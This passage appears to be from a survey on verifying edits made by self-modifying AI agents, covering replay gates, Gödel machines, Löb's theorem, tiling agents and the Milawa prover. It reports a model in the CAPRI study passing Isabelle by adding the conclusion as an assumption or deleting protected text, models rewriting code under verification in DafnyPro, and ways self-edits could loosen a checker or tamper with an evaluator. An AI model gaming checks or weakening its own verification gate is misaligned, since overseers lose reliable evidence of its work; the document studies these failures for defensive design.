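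A gate that checked only the original failure would have accepted the 211 rules that fixed their target but made a protected case worse. These rules make up 55 per cent of the 383 rejected on replay, which is not the rate at which self-written rules cause damage. Replay also accepted 420 rules, so the gate detected damage to protected behaviour alongside a successful fix in 26 per cent of the 803 rules decided by replay.

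Even the 26 per cent is not an estimate of how often such damage occurs, because the harness checked at most two protected cases per round. If a rule harms 5 per cent of protected cases and the harness picks two at random, there is a 90 per cent chance that the rule harms neither. Some of the 211 regressions may also be due to chance rather than to the edit, because an agent's behaviour varies between runs and Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often a second replay would give the same result.

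Replay settled about a third of the 2,306 rules the agents proposed. For the rest, the harness used a forward trial, which checks whether the original failure becomes less frequent over the next three sessions. This trial includes no protected cases, so it cannot detect damage to them. The four runs on command-line tasks used only forward trials, because replay would have required rebuilding the task environment. The harness rejected no rules in those runs.

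To catch problems that build up across rules, the harness also replays its stored cases with every active rule available and checks for a drop of at least 0.05 on any measure. This did not prevent a decline when GPT-5.6 Luna worked on the app tasks. Its average score was 0.017 higher with the harness than without it in the first quarter of the run, but 0.016 lower in the last quarter. Between those quarters, the average number of active rules grew from 13 to 70, and every rule had passed the gate individually.

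A small loss spread over many tasks can stay below the 0.05 threshold in each. The stored cases also came only from sessions in which the harness had confirmed a failure, so they did not represent the full range of tasks. Tayebati and colleagues suggest that the rules may have conflicted, or the growing collection may have competed for the model's attention. Their data cannot separate these explanations.

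There is limited evidence that accumulating rules harms performance. Of the five configurations tracked over time, only Luna got worse as its rules multiplied. GPT-5.6 Terra went from 10 to 47 rules on the same tasks and kept its advantage. Even if rules had no effect over time, at least one of five configurations would show a trend as strong as Luna's about one time in ten.

The study also doesn't show how much the gate helped. Agents with the harness had higher average scores in all 16 comparisons, but only two differences were statistically clear. No comparison included an agent that kept the same rules without testing them first, so the improvement could have come from the rules rather than the gate.

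Selecting protected cases for their relevance to the new rule might reveal more damage with the same number of replays. SYNAPSE similarly selects tests through neighbouring instructions. Tayebati and colleagues call relevance ranking an important variant but have not tested it.

### Combining edits that were made separately

*ModularRSI* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) resolves conflicts between edits in a separate stage. It divides an agent's harness into five modules, which handle the main loop, tools, new output from the environment, the conversation history and the decision that a task is finished. The system makes a series of edits to each module from the same starting point, without access to the edits to the other four. It then combines the modules and runs one more round, in which a coding agent looks for conflicts and repairs them.

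Edits can conflict where modules depend on each other. For example, one module recommends when to stop work on a task, but an edited main loop can override that recommendation. An edit that makes the agent check its work before stopping could therefore do well in its own series but have no effect after the merge.

The instructions for the final round limit the coding agent to one coherent repair and forbid it to add new capabilities. It should remove or merge redundant functions if it can, and write a replacement only if nothing else will work. It receives a list of possible conflicts from a code analysis, but must treat them as leads and look for supporting evidence in recorded runs.

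Wu and colleagues tested the resulting harnesses on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The original harness succeeded in 47.57 per cent of attempts. Editing a single module raised the success rate to between 49.44 and 50.56 per cent, and the final combined harness reached 52.43 per cent. Editing all five modules jointly, with the same overall budget, lowered the rate to 44.19 per cent.

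The five modules' separate gains added up to 11.59 percentage points, but the combined harness gained only 4.86. Some modules may have helped with the same tasks, or they may have interfered with each other. The edits to the module that handles new output had cut the average number of steps per attempt from 34.7 to 22.5, but the combined harness took 35.6. The comparison does not include the five modules combined without the final round, so it does not show how much the conflict repairs contributed.

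## Proof as the condition for acceptance

A test checks one case, while a proof can cover infinitely many. If an agent's code always checks for permission before running the delete command, an engineer can prove that the agent never deletes a file without permission, whatever documents and requests it receives. Requiring such a proof before accepting a modification removes the need to sample cases. But the proof depends on assumptions about the machine, the property and the program, and an error in any of these leaves cases that the proof doesn't really cover.

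### How the Gödel machine works

*Gödel Machines* describes a computer that runs through a single series of time steps. Its initial program has two parts. One chooses actions and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for a proof that changing the program would be worthwhile. The machine can rewrite both parts.

The search starts from axioms, which describe:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the memory;
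- rewards and costs, such as a penalty when a robot hits an obstacle;
- the environment, often as a set of possible probability distributions over its responses;
- standard mathematics, including arithmetic and probability theory;
- the initial contents of the memory, including the program itself;
- the utility function, which is usually the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

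Including the program in its own axioms is not circular, because a program can print its own text.

The proof searcher runs small programs called proof techniques. A technique builds a proof line by line. It can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, or record an observed memory value as a theorem, but it has no instruction for adding an arbitrary statement. The technique also writes a proposed replacement program, called *switchprog*.

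Each technique w has a prior probability P(w), which shrinks exponentially with the technique's length. In phase i, the searcher runs every technique whose probability is at least 2⁻ⁱ for up to 2ⁱ × P(w) steps. A technique that needs 1,000 steps and has a probability of 1/1,024 finishes in phase 20, where it gets 1,024 steps. By then, the whole search may have used about two million steps. This overhead is a constant factor for any given technique, but it can be enormous for a long one.

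The search succeeds when a proof ends in a target theorem, which has this form for some time t:

U(switch to *switchprog* at t) > U(continue the current program at t)

The machine then checks that t has not already passed, waits until t and hands control to *switchprog*, which can rewrite everything except a few parts reserved for the hardware. A proof doesn't always require calculating the two utilities. It may be easy to show, for example, that making part of the proof searcher twice as fast will save more time than the short edit takes.

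If the current program continues, so does its search, so the right-hand side already counts any better replacement the searcher might find later. A proof of the target theorem therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that each switch is globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the initial search method.

### One proof for all later changes

The first switch could replace the proof searcher itself. Schmidhuber guards against destructive changes after that by using a utility function that covers the rest of the machine's life. A proof that a switch is worthwhile must therefore already take into account all the later self-changes it makes possible, so no separate proof about them is needed.

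A proof that the switch is good on balance does not guarantee that every later change will be an improvement or that the machine will obey a prohibition. For example, a switch with a 99 per cent chance of a large gain and a 1 per cent chance of leading to a forbidden action can still have higher expected utility than not switching. To preserve a prohibition, designers would have to build it into the utility function, for example by scoring the worst case instead of the average, which Schmidhuber's framework allows.

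The proof also has to predict what a successor will do after finding proofs of its own, which is difficult because of Löb's theorem.

Some useful changes cannot be proved useful. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system with a computable list of axioms and enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber accepts that his Gödel machine will ignore an improvement whose utility is undecidable from its axioms. It will also miss improvements whose proofs need more time or memory than it has. Requiring a proof is therefore sound relative to the machine's axioms but incomplete. If the machine never finds a proof, it runs its initial program for its whole lifetime, however poor that program is.

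### Where uncovered cases reappear

A proof covers every case that its axioms allow. If an axiom wrongly rules out a case that can occur, the proof gives no protection in that case, just as a test suite gives none for a case it leaves out.

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but for a real machine they must also be true. The axiom "memory changes only when an instruction changes it" is consistent, but it is false for a computer in which radiation can flip a bit. Schmidhuber acknowledges that physical hardware makes errors and suggests a probabilistic version of the machine, in which theorems hold only with some probability.

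Axioms about the environment are harder to get right. A proof that the document agent never acts without authorisation might assume that a company's permission service always answers correctly. If the service approves every request during an outage, the agent can take unauthorised actions even though every step of the proof is valid.

The stated property can also leave something out. An edit to a game may provably preserve everything the player sees and still delete the comments that the game's author reads in the editor. Whether that deletion is harmful depends on how behaviour is defined, and the proof applies only to the definition that someone wrote down.

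Finally, the theorem may describe a model that differs from the program that runs. The Gödel machine faces this problem whenever it records a value from its own memory as a theorem, because reading the value can change it. The machine must first check that the value will not change while it reads, or the theorem could be false.

### A proved model and an unproved checker

Si and Zhang (2026), in *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs*, measured errors at this boundary. Their system, CertiBlock, tidies up programs in Scratch, a language children use to build games from blocks. An optimiser proposes an edit, and a separate checker accepts or rejects it. For example, a script might move a character to one position and then to another before the screen redraws. Removing the first move changes nothing for the player, unless the character draws a line as it moves or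 another block copies or reads its position in between.

CertiBlock's optimiser attaches a certificate that names the type of edit and its location. Si and Zhang trace this approach to proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997. There, the supplier of a program attaches a proof that it obeys a safety policy, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. Finding a proof can take a lot of work, but checking it is usually quick, so the recipient need not trust the supplier. CertiBlock's certificates contain only hints, and the checker works out every condition again.

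Si and Zhang proved in the proof assistant Lean that removing an overwritten command preserves what the player observes, as long as nothing depends on the old value before it is overwritten. The theorem is about an abstract model of Scratch, so it applies to real games only if the model includes all the program state that affects what the player observes, and Scratch loads programs as the model describes. Si and Zhang tested these assumptions but did not prove them. The checker they use is a separate Python program of 9,921 lines, and they have no proof that it matches the Lean version.

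An audit found eight cases where the checker accepted an edit it should have rejected. The tests for each type of edit had missed all eight. In one, the checker allowed the removal of an unused costume. Scratch numbers a character's costumes, so the removal renumbered the later ones, and another character was displaying one of those numbers on screen.

Six of the eight errors involved types of edit for which Si and Zhang had no machine-checked theorem. The other two involved overwritten visual commands, which a theorem did cover. That theorem was correct, but the Python checker did not account for some ways the old value could affect the game, such as when a sound block gives the screen time to redraw.

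After fixing these errors, Si and Zhang tested the checker by adding a second, undeclared change to each of a set of edits that the optimiser had proposed. The checker rejected all 4,278 altered versions. This is good evidence that it detects undeclared changes, but the problem found in the audit was that it misjudged the effects of a declared edit. Running games in the real Scratch software before and after an edit is a more relevant test. Of 394 accepted edits, 388 produced no difference that a player could observe, and the other 6 were in games that did not behave reproducibly enough to compare. Each comparison covered only 240 steps, with fixed random choices and blank answers to any questions, so the evidence that the proof applies to real games comes from tests that do not cover every case.

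### Candidates that change what is to be proved

A proposer can also satisfy a proof checker by changing the statement or program that the proof is about. In *CAPRI*, Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol to repair twelve failed proofs in the proof assistant Isabelle. They specified which text it could edit, normally just the body of the proof. In 180 runs, Isabelle accepted 144 final candidates, but six had altered text that the model was not allowed to edit. One added the desired conclusion as an assumption, which made the theorem trivial to prove. The other five deleted surrounding text.

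Isabelle made no mistake in accepting them, because each altered file was formally valid. Woodcock and colleagues therefore use a rule with two conditions. For an original version R, a candidate R′ and a contract C that states what may change:

Accept(R, R′, C) = Build(R′) and Conforms(R, R′, C)

Build means that Isabelle accepts the candidate. Conforms means that all protected text is unchanged, the theorem to be proved is still there, and the candidate contains no forbidden command, such as one that accepts a theorem without proof. Build checks only the candidate, so it cannot detect whether the candidate proves the original theorem or an easier one.

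All six violations came from workflows that let the model edit a whole file and make up to four attempts. They were 8.7 per cent of the 69 candidates that Isabelle accepted in those workflows. When the model could return only the body of the proof, 36 runs produced 29 valid repairs and no violations. The comparable whole-file workflow produced 31 valid repairs and three violations, so the restriction reduced the number of valid repairs only slightly here. The study tested one model on tasks from the researchers' own projects, so these rates may not apply elsewhere.

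The same problem occurs with proofs about programs. In *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026), language models add annotations to programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. An annotation might state a condition that holds each time a loop repeats, which helps the verifier complete its proof. The models often have to write out the whole program again, and they can change it in the process. In one example, a model changed the line `b := a+1` to `b := a`. Any proof would then be about a different program from the one the user wanted to verify.

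Banerjee and colleagues prevent this by removing the annotations from the model's version and comparing the remaining code with the original. If anything differs, they reject the candidate before running the verifier. Their main results don't include how often models made such changes.

A self-modifying system needs a different contract, because its edits are meant to change the program. This contract protects the statement of the property, the axioms, and any code that an edit is not allowed to change. If a candidate can weaken the property in each round, every round can end in a valid proof while the original property is lost.

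### Rice's theorem

Comparing two pieces of text always gives an answer. It is harder to answer questions about a program's behaviour, meaning the output, if any, that it gives for each input. Rice's theorem (1953) states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) reproduces the usual proof, which shows that an algorithm for deciding the property could also decide whether a program halts (eventually finishes). Suppose an algorithm D could decide whether any given program will ever delete a file without permission. For any program M and input w, we can write a new program that first simulates M on w, without affecting real files, and then deletes a file without permission if the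 simulation finishes. The new program makes this deletion exactly when M halts on w, so D could decide whether any program halts on any input, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

The theorem rules out a gate that always reaches a decision, accepts every program with the property and rejects every program without it. People can still prove the property for particular programs, or for every program in a suitably restricted class. The theorem also does not apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains a delete command. Questions about what a program does within a fixed number of steps on a finite list of inputs are decidable too, as with the time limit Moser and colleagues considered. Schmidhuber similarly notes that the Gödel machine has to deal with only a limited number of events in its lifetime.

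A gate can also be sound for unrestricted programs if it rejects whatever it cannot decide. For example, it could search for a proof for an hour, accept the candidate if it finds one and reject it otherwise. Every accepted candidate has the property if the axioms are true and the proof checker is correct. Some rejected candidates may have it too, but rejecting them does not affect the induction over accepted edits.

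An even simpler gate would reject any candidate whose text contains a delete command. This gate is sound if programs have no other way to delete files, but it also rejects every program that deletes files properly.

The number of good edits that such a gate rejects depends on which edits people or models propose. CertiBlock's checker rejects some edits involving message names with non-English characters, because it cannot determine how Scratch will match upper and lower case. It still accepted at least one edit in 283 of 300 sampled projects. Most of those edits removed unused items, which is fairly easy to justify. A preliminary scan found possible removals of overwritten visual commands in 27 projects, and the checker accepted a removal in 17 of those projects.

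### An argument that lasting certification is impossible

In a preprint, Gumbau Mezquita uses Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can certify that a general self-modifying system will stay safe. A general system here is one that is Turing-complete (able to carry out any computation) and can modify itself without restriction. A system whose behaviour eventually stops changing does not count as general.

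The argument represents self-modification as a function Φ that turns a program x into its next version, Φ(x). Let P be the safety property. The theorem assumes that:

- Φ gives a result for every program, and an algorithm can compute it;
- programs that behave identically have successors that behave identically;
- a program that never produces any output lacks P, and so does its successor;
- Φ turns at least one program that has P into one that lacks it.

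A program x keeps its status if x and Φ(x) both have P or both lack it. By the assumption about programs that behave identically, whether a program keeps its status depends only on its behaviour. The program with no output keeps its status, since it is unsafe both before and after Φ is applied, but the safe program that Φ makes unsafe does not. Because the property holds for some programs and not others, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it keeps its status.

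The assumption about programs with no output excludes most prohibitions, because a program that does nothing cannot violate them. This is easy to fix, since Rice's theorem applies whenever some programs keep their status and others do not.

Gumbau Mezquita then draws a stronger conclusion, that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will have a safe successor. Lasting certification would then be possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. This conclusion does not follow from the theorem, as an example in the preprint shows. In it, P means producing an output for every input, and Φ produces a program that answers at most one input. No successor ever has P, so anyone who knows that the current program is safe can predict that the next one will be unsafe. No algorithm can decide in this example whether the current program is safe, but the conclusion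 takes that as known.

The conclusion does hold for some other kinds of self-modification. Suppose that P means answering question 1 correctly, and that each new version answers question 1 the way the old version would have answered question 2. We cannot infer the old version's answer to question 2 from the fact that it has P, and no algorithm can determine for every such program whether that answer is correct. So some self-modifying systems are unpredictable in this sense at their next step, but the theorem does not show that all general ones are.

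Some checks accept or reject a program based only on its behaviour on a finite list of inputs. Gumbau Mezquita calls such a check "faithful" if it accepts every program that behaves correctly on those inputs. For any faithful check, one can construct a series of unsafe versions that the check accepts, because each version behaves correctly on the listed inputs and incorrectly on all others.

That result is correct, and it describes a pure coverage failure. The series is unsafe from the start, so it does not show an edit making a safe system unsafe. Another construction in the preprint does show this, by changing a safe program's behaviour on a single unlisted input.

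A gate that reads code or checks proofs can establish facts about a program's behaviour on infinitely many inputs. For example, reading a program whose only instruction is "output 0" is enough to establish that it never outputs 1, whatever the input. This contradicts the preprint's claim that any check that finishes can examine only a limited part of a program's behaviour. Proofs about larger programs also cover inputs that nobody has listed.

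Gumbau Mezquita also objects that certifying each version separately never certifies that safety will last, partly because a new version may start acting before anyone has checked it. A gate prevents such early action by keeping the current version in use until the check is complete. If the first version is safe and every adopted version has a valid proof of safety, then by induction every version that runs is safe. Nobody can know in advance which future edits will have proofs, so the system may stop improving, but this uncertainty does not make it unsafe.

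### Restricting the permitted edits

The preprint acknowledges that the theorem may not apply to a system that can make only certain kinds of change, and describes this restriction as a sacrifice of some capacity for self-improvement. The sacrifice can be small, since the theorem requires Φ to turn some safe program into an unsafe one, which is impossible if every permitted edit preserves safety.

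For example, an agent might consist of a planner f, which proposes actions, and a guard g, which carries out permitted actions and replaces any other with a refusal. Edits may replace the planner with any program but may not change the guard. Version t then responds to an input with g(fₜ(input)). Every version avoids prohibited actions, whatever its planner does, and people can establish this before seeing any edits. The planner can be Turing-complete and the agent's behaviour can keep changing forever, so lasting certification does not require a system to stop changing.

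An agent that cannot edit its guard loses only the ability to behave in forbidden ways, though Gumbau Mezquita could reply that it is not fully general by the preprint's definition. Any program that obeys the prohibition can serve as the planner, and the guard will leave its behaviour unchanged.

This method works for properties that a guard can check one action at a time, such as whether each deletion has a valid permission. It would not work for a requirement that every answer be correct, because the guard would need to know the correct answers. The method also requires that every action pass through the guard and that no edit can change the guard. A proof about f and g does not establish either condition, because both are claims about the running system.

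## Edits that change the checker itself

The planner in that example can change freely because the guard stays fixed. A system may also propose edits to the part that evaluates edits, such as its proof checker, test suite or acceptance rule. It uses the old criterion to decide whether to adopt such an edit and, if it adopts the edit, uses the new criterion to evaluate every later one.

Suppose the document agent's gate adopts a candidate only if it passes every test, and an edit lowers the requirement to 99 per cent of tests. The candidate with this edit answers every question as the incumbent did, so it passes every test and the gate adopts it. The next edit can then break a prohibition in a few tested cases and still be adopted, although the original gate would have rejected it. Tests of the agent's answers can't detect the lowered requirement, because it affects only decisions about future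 candidates.

The induction over accepted edits therefore needs a stronger invariant when edits can change the gate. Each version must have the required property, and its gate must accept only candidates that have both the property and an equally sound gate. If the original gate is sound, it is enough that each new gate accepts only candidates the previous gate would also have accepted, because every later gate then accepts only what the original would have.

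It is easy to misjudge whether a change makes a checker stricter. Adding test cases makes it stricter if it requires a perfect score, but can make it more lenient if the pass mark is 99 per cent. For example, a candidate that passes 890 of 900 cases scores 98.9 per cent and fails. Adding 100 easy cases that it passes raises its score to 990 of 1,000, which is enough to pass.

### Löb's theorem

In 1955 the mathematician Martin Löb proved a theorem that limits how far a gate that relies on proofs can avoid such mistakes by proving that the next gate is reliable.

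Let T be a consistent formal theory with a computable list of axioms and enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. Write □φ for the statement "T proves φ". This is really a statement about numbers, since a proof is a finite string of symbols and a number can encode it. Löb's theorem is:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, T can prove □φ → φ only for statements φ that it also proves, even though □φ → φ just means that T's proofs of φ are reliable.

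The derivation uses three facts about provability:

- If T proves φ, then T proves □φ, because it can verify a given proof by calculation.
- T proves that □(φ → ψ) and □φ together imply □ψ.
- T proves □φ → □□φ.

The proof also uses a self-referential sentence L, chosen so that T proves that L is equivalent to (□L → φ). Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists. Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ.

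1. T proves L → (□L → φ), so it also proves □L → □(□L → φ).
2. It therefore proves □L → (□□L → □φ).
3. Since T proves □L → □□L, it proves □L → □φ.
4. By the supposition, it then proves □L → φ.
5. This statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and hence □L.
6. Lines 4 and 5 together give a proof of φ.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when φ is "0 = 1". If a theory T proves "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it has in effect proved its own consistency. By Löb's theorem, T also proves 0 = 1, so T is inconsistent.

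### The obstacle for agents that act on proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider an agent that takes an action only after proving in a formal theory T that the action is safe. One possible action is to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T, which amounts to the agent rewriting itself.

Safe(b) means "if the successor does b, no harm results", and □Safe(b) means that Safe(b) is provable in T, the formal system the parent uses. By studying the successor's code, the parent can prove that □Safe(b) is true whenever the successor does b. To approve the successor, the parent needs Safe(b) itself, and getting there from □Safe(b) requires the implication □Safe(b) → Safe(b). By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication only for actions that it already proves safe.

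To fill the gap, the parent needs an argument that covers all the successor's actions at once, including ones the parent has never considered. It could instead work out every action in advance, but then there would be little point in building the successor. If T proved □Safe(b) → Safe(b) for every b, it would also prove Safe(b) for every b, including the deletion of all the user's files.

The obstacle leaves the gate sound but makes it less complete. If T's theorems are true, everything the successor does is safe, and people who accept T can see this. But the parent can't derive it within T, so it rejects a good successor.

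Careless repairs are more dangerous. Suppose designers add □φ → φ as an axiom for every φ, where □ means "provable in the enlarged theory". By Löb's theorem, the enlarged theory then proves everything, so a gate that relies on it accepts every edit.

A subtler repair defines an action as acceptable if it is safe or if T proves it acceptable:

Acceptable(b) ↔ Safe(b) or □Acceptable(b)

This definition lets T prove □Acceptable(b) → Acceptable(b), so by Löb's theorem T proves every action acceptable. The chain of approvals contains no proof of safety, although the definition seems to require one at the end.

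### Ways around the obstacle

A parent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be the starting theory, and let each Tₙ₊₁ contain Tₙ plus the axioms □ₙφ → φ, where □ₙ means "Tₙ proves". No theory in this series has such an axiom about itself, so Löb's theorem does not make it inconsistent. An agent that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, and so on down to T₀, where the chain ends after five rewrites. Extending the series with infinite ordinals, which continue counting past all the ordinary numbers, still allows only finitely many rewrites, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

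Each step down also reduces what the system can prove. In one game, a player cuts heads off a hydra that keeps growing new ones. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the natural numbers, can prove for each particular height of hydra that the player always wins eventually. It can't prove this for all heights at once, but the next theory up can. A successor one level down may therefore be unable to justify an action that its parent could.

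Yudkowsky and Herreshoff construct a chain that never runs out. Its theories, U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on, are all at least as strong as one base theory, and each has axioms about the reliability of the next. The simple version of this idea fails. U₀ can prove that adding one to every index in a U₀ proof gives a U₁ proof, which leads to a proof of its own reliability and hence of everything. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff prevent this by adding a condition to the axioms of each Uₙ:

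if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory, then (Uₙ₊₁ proves φ) → φ

With Peano arithmetic as the base, U₀ can verify the condition for any particular n by calculation. It can't prove the condition for all n, because that would amount to proving set theory consistent. As a result, it can no longer shift every proof up by one. The drawback is that U₀ proves that some n encodes a contradiction in set theory, a claim mathematicians generally believe to be false. An agent that reasons in U₀ might lock a user's account until a program finds such a contradiction, because it has "proved" that the lock will eventually open.

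Their other main construction, parametric polymorphism, uses a single theory with an extra symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number. It has the axiom:

if κ > 0 and the theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1)

Suppose a parent must ensure that nothing goes wrong in the next κ steps, and handing over to a successor takes one step. The successor acts only on proofs that its actions are safe for κ steps. The parent can conclude from this only that those actions are safe for κ − 1 steps, but that is enough because the handover has already used one step. If κ is 0, the requirement is met automatically. The parent and all its successors can therefore use the same theory.

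Induction shows that the theory makes sense for every value of κ. If κ is 0, the new axiom never applies. If all the axioms are true when κ is n, then so are all the theorems, and the new axiom is therefore true when κ is n + 1. People outside the system can choose κ as large as they like, so the guarantee can cover any finite number of steps, but not an unlimited future. It is also unclear what κ would mean to an agent whose beliefs depend on it.

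These constructions all let a parent approve successors whose choices it can't foresee. Fallenstein and Soares call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection. The makers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they could expect it to try to win. The Arbital article *Vingean reflection* describes the formal version as a rule that proofs refer to a successor's actions only in general statements, such as "for every action b". The concept describes what a solution must achieve but does not supply one. The work that Fallenstein and Soares review uses proof-based agents because they are easy to study formally, although real agents are unlikely to rely entirely on proofs.

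An agent is reflectively stable if it wants its future self to think the way it thinks now. The research note *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens an assumption in Demski, Hsia and Rapoport's work on self-trust, that an agent knows exactly which choice its future self will find best. If this knowledge is wrong by at most ε, the error passes into the final result without growing, but it does not disappear by itself. Unless the agent learns to predict its own choices ever more accurately, it may continue to see a small advantage in changing how it decides.

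### A theorem prover that replaces its checker

*The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes a program that starts with a simple proof checker and replaces it ten times, each time with a more powerful one. The original checker accepts only proofs that spell out every elementary step. A later checker may accept shortcuts, such as regrouping the parts of an "or" statement in one step instead of eight elementary ones.

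Milawa has a command called *switch* that installs a new checker. It works only if the checker currently in use has accepted a proof of a "fidelity claim":

For every proof that the new checker accepts, there is a proof of the same conclusion that the original checker accepts.

To justify a shortcut, Davis wrote a function that expands any use of it into elementary steps, and then proved that the function always produces a valid proof of the right conclusion. Because of this proof, Milawa never has to run the expansion when it uses the shortcut.

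The original checker had to accept the fidelity claim for the second checker (level 2) without any shortcuts. That proof involved 4,188 theorems and took up 1.7 gigabytes. Each new checker then made the next proof shorter. Davis and Myreen compared the sizes of proofs of one moderately difficult theorem at different levels:

| Checker | Size of proof (million data cells) | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
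| Level 1 (original) | Too large to construct with 25 gigabytes of memory | – |
| Level 2 | 8,289 | 8.7 hours |
| Level 6 | 426 | 46 minutes |
| Level 11 | 27 | 2.7 minutes |

Milawa avoids Löb's obstacle because the fidelity claim compares two checkers. It has the form "if the new checker proves φ, the original checker can prove φ", and Löb's theorem doesn't prevent a theory from proving statements of this form. Milawa never has to prove "if the original checker proves φ, then φ is true". It also follows its rule for switching checkers without having to prove that the rule is a good one.

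The original checker's reliability has to be established separately. Davis and Myreen proved it in HOL4, a different theorem prover with a more powerful logic. Their theorem covers Milawa's logic, its 1,700-line core program and the software that runs it, down to the machine code. It shows that Milawa never proves a false statement, no matter how anyone uses *switch*. People still have to rely on the hardware, HOL4 and a small unverified program that starts the system.

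This assurance rules out any increase in what Milawa can prove in principle. Level 11 makes many proofs practical that were impractical at level 1, but every theorem it accepts already had a proof in the original logic. A fidelity claim could therefore justify adding a new axiom to a system only if the axiom was already provable.

A fidelity claim also does not protect against a checker that is too strict. Davis and Myreen note that installing a checker that accepts no proofs would be safe. Milawa would remain sound but could never switch checkers again, because the new one would reject every fidelity claim. They avoid this by making each new checker also accept the old kinds of step.

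### Whether to solve the problem in advance

Milawa has a fixed logic and a precise definition of a valid proof. An AI system that revises its own standards of reasoning may have neither, and researchers disagree about whether they need a theory of these revisions before they build such a system.

Paul Christiano (2014), in *Stable self-improvement as a research problem*, doubts that this problem should be a priority for AI safety. He expects a reasoner as capable as a person to treat a change to itself like any other decision under uncertainty, including uncertainty about mathematical facts it hasn't worked out. People routinely rely on their future judgement without proof that it will be sound. If Christiano is right, developers will probably solve the problem while building such a reasoner, or can leave the reasoner to solve it.

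According to one reply, an AI might not be able to acquire every standard of reasoning that people have. The usual axioms of arithmetic are also true of structures that contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones, and no computable list of first-order axioms can rule these structures out. An AI that began with only such axioms might never arrive at the human idea of the ordinary numbers, and might dismiss it as a human error. This matters for a guarantee that covers "any finite number of edits", because "finite" refers to the ordinary numbers. According to the same reply, though, the AI could adopt set theory because it is useful, and then define the ordinary numbers within it.

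Supporters of the tiling programme have also argued that ordinary judgement is too unreliable for a long series of changes. If an agent rewrites itself a billion times, and each rewrite has a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting its goals, the chance that at least one corrupts them is about 63 per cent. They see no way to reach the necessary confidence in most of these rewrites without formal proof. This is a good argument for caution about long series of edits, but an agent that can't reach that confidence could also make fewer edits.

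Löb's obstacle can arise even when the successor's code is short and easy to analyse, because the difficult step is inferring "the action is safe" from "the successor has a proof". Critics point out that people routinely prove facts about programs even though the general problem is undecidable, but this bears on Rice's theorem and does not remove Löb's obstacle.

Christiano's argument seems strongest for a reasoner that already has good standards and can keep its current version when in doubt. If its standards are poor, it will judge any proposed correction by those same standards.

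### The evaluative lock

*What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* describes this difficulty in general terms and calls it the evaluative lock. The paper distinguishes a system's rules, the mechanisms that change them, and the criteria that determine which changes the system keeps. Suppose a criterion N changes to N′. If N authorised the change, N′ still depends on N for its approval. If another criterion authorised it, someone must state what that criterion is and how it relates to N.

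*What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* treats every guarantee as relative to a criterion that stays fixed during the judgement. A later edit may change that criterion, so approval at each step is not enough for a guarantee over many steps. The argument is conceptual, and it doesn't imply that changing a criterion is unsafe.

Suppose each gate allows an edit to lower the pass mark by up to half a percentage point. Ten edits, each passing the gate in force at the time, can lower it from 100 to 95 per cent, although a direct change to 95 would have failed the first gate. Milawa cannot drift in this way because every fidelity claim refers to the original checker, not the most recent one.

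A criterion can change through contact with the environment, by committing to an experience whose effect on one's values is hard to predict, or through trials on an isolated copy. Trials are the easiest to arrange for software. The system can let a copy use the new criterion for a while, but it still judges the results by the old one. If the old criterion does not cover privacy, for instance, a trial will not show that the new one protects privacy better.

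The paper finds no uncontroversial example of a current AI system that revises its own evaluation criterion. People set the selection criteria even for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites the code it uses to improve itself.

### Protected and unrestricted checkers

A protected verification layer keeps the evaluator, test data and acceptance rule out of reach of the system's edits. The system can still change its prompts, tools, memory, learned policy and the way it proposes edits. People need to establish only once that the layer is sound, and their argument then covers every edit the system will propose. Löb's obstacle does not arise, because the system never has to approve its own standard of proof. People outside the system have already approved it, and they can use a stronger theory than the layer does.

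Protecting a checker from edits also preserves its mistakes. In the airline tests by Tayebati and colleagues, the replay limit used the wrong unit, so many replays stopped too early. An agent that noticed this could not have corrected it if the limit was part of a protected layer. A checker that stays the same can also become too slow, as Milawa's original one did, or its test cases can become outdated as users' requests change.

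Making the test suite read-only may not be enough, because a candidate might still be able to change a library that the evaluator loads or a log it uses to calculate the score. If the evaluator is a language model, the candidate's output can also influence the verdict. The guarantee requires that edits can affect the evaluator's decision only through the behaviour it is supposed to assess.

A system that can modify itself without restriction can repair a faulty test, write a faster checker or replace a badly stated property with a better one. It can also make its tests, checker or properties worse. Once it adopts a new gate, earlier guarantees about accepted edits no longer apply to future edits unless someone shows how the new gate relates to the old one. A high score on the old test suite does not show this, as the change from a perfect score to 99 per cent illustrates.

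Some designs fall between these extremes. Some researchers would accept a fixed upper level in a learning system if the level below it could still become very capable, because fixing that level might make it easier to argue that the system will have the desired properties. Milawa is similarly divided, in that its checker can change but the program that handles *switch* and requires the fidelity claim cannot.

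A gate based on tests could work in the same way. A small fixed program could let the system add tests and conditions, but adopt a candidate only if it passed both the old requirements and the new ones. Changes could only make the gate stricter, so it would never adopt anything the original would have rejected. However, one badly written test could block every later improvement, and someone outside the system would have to remove it.

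## What a passed test suite shows about untested cases

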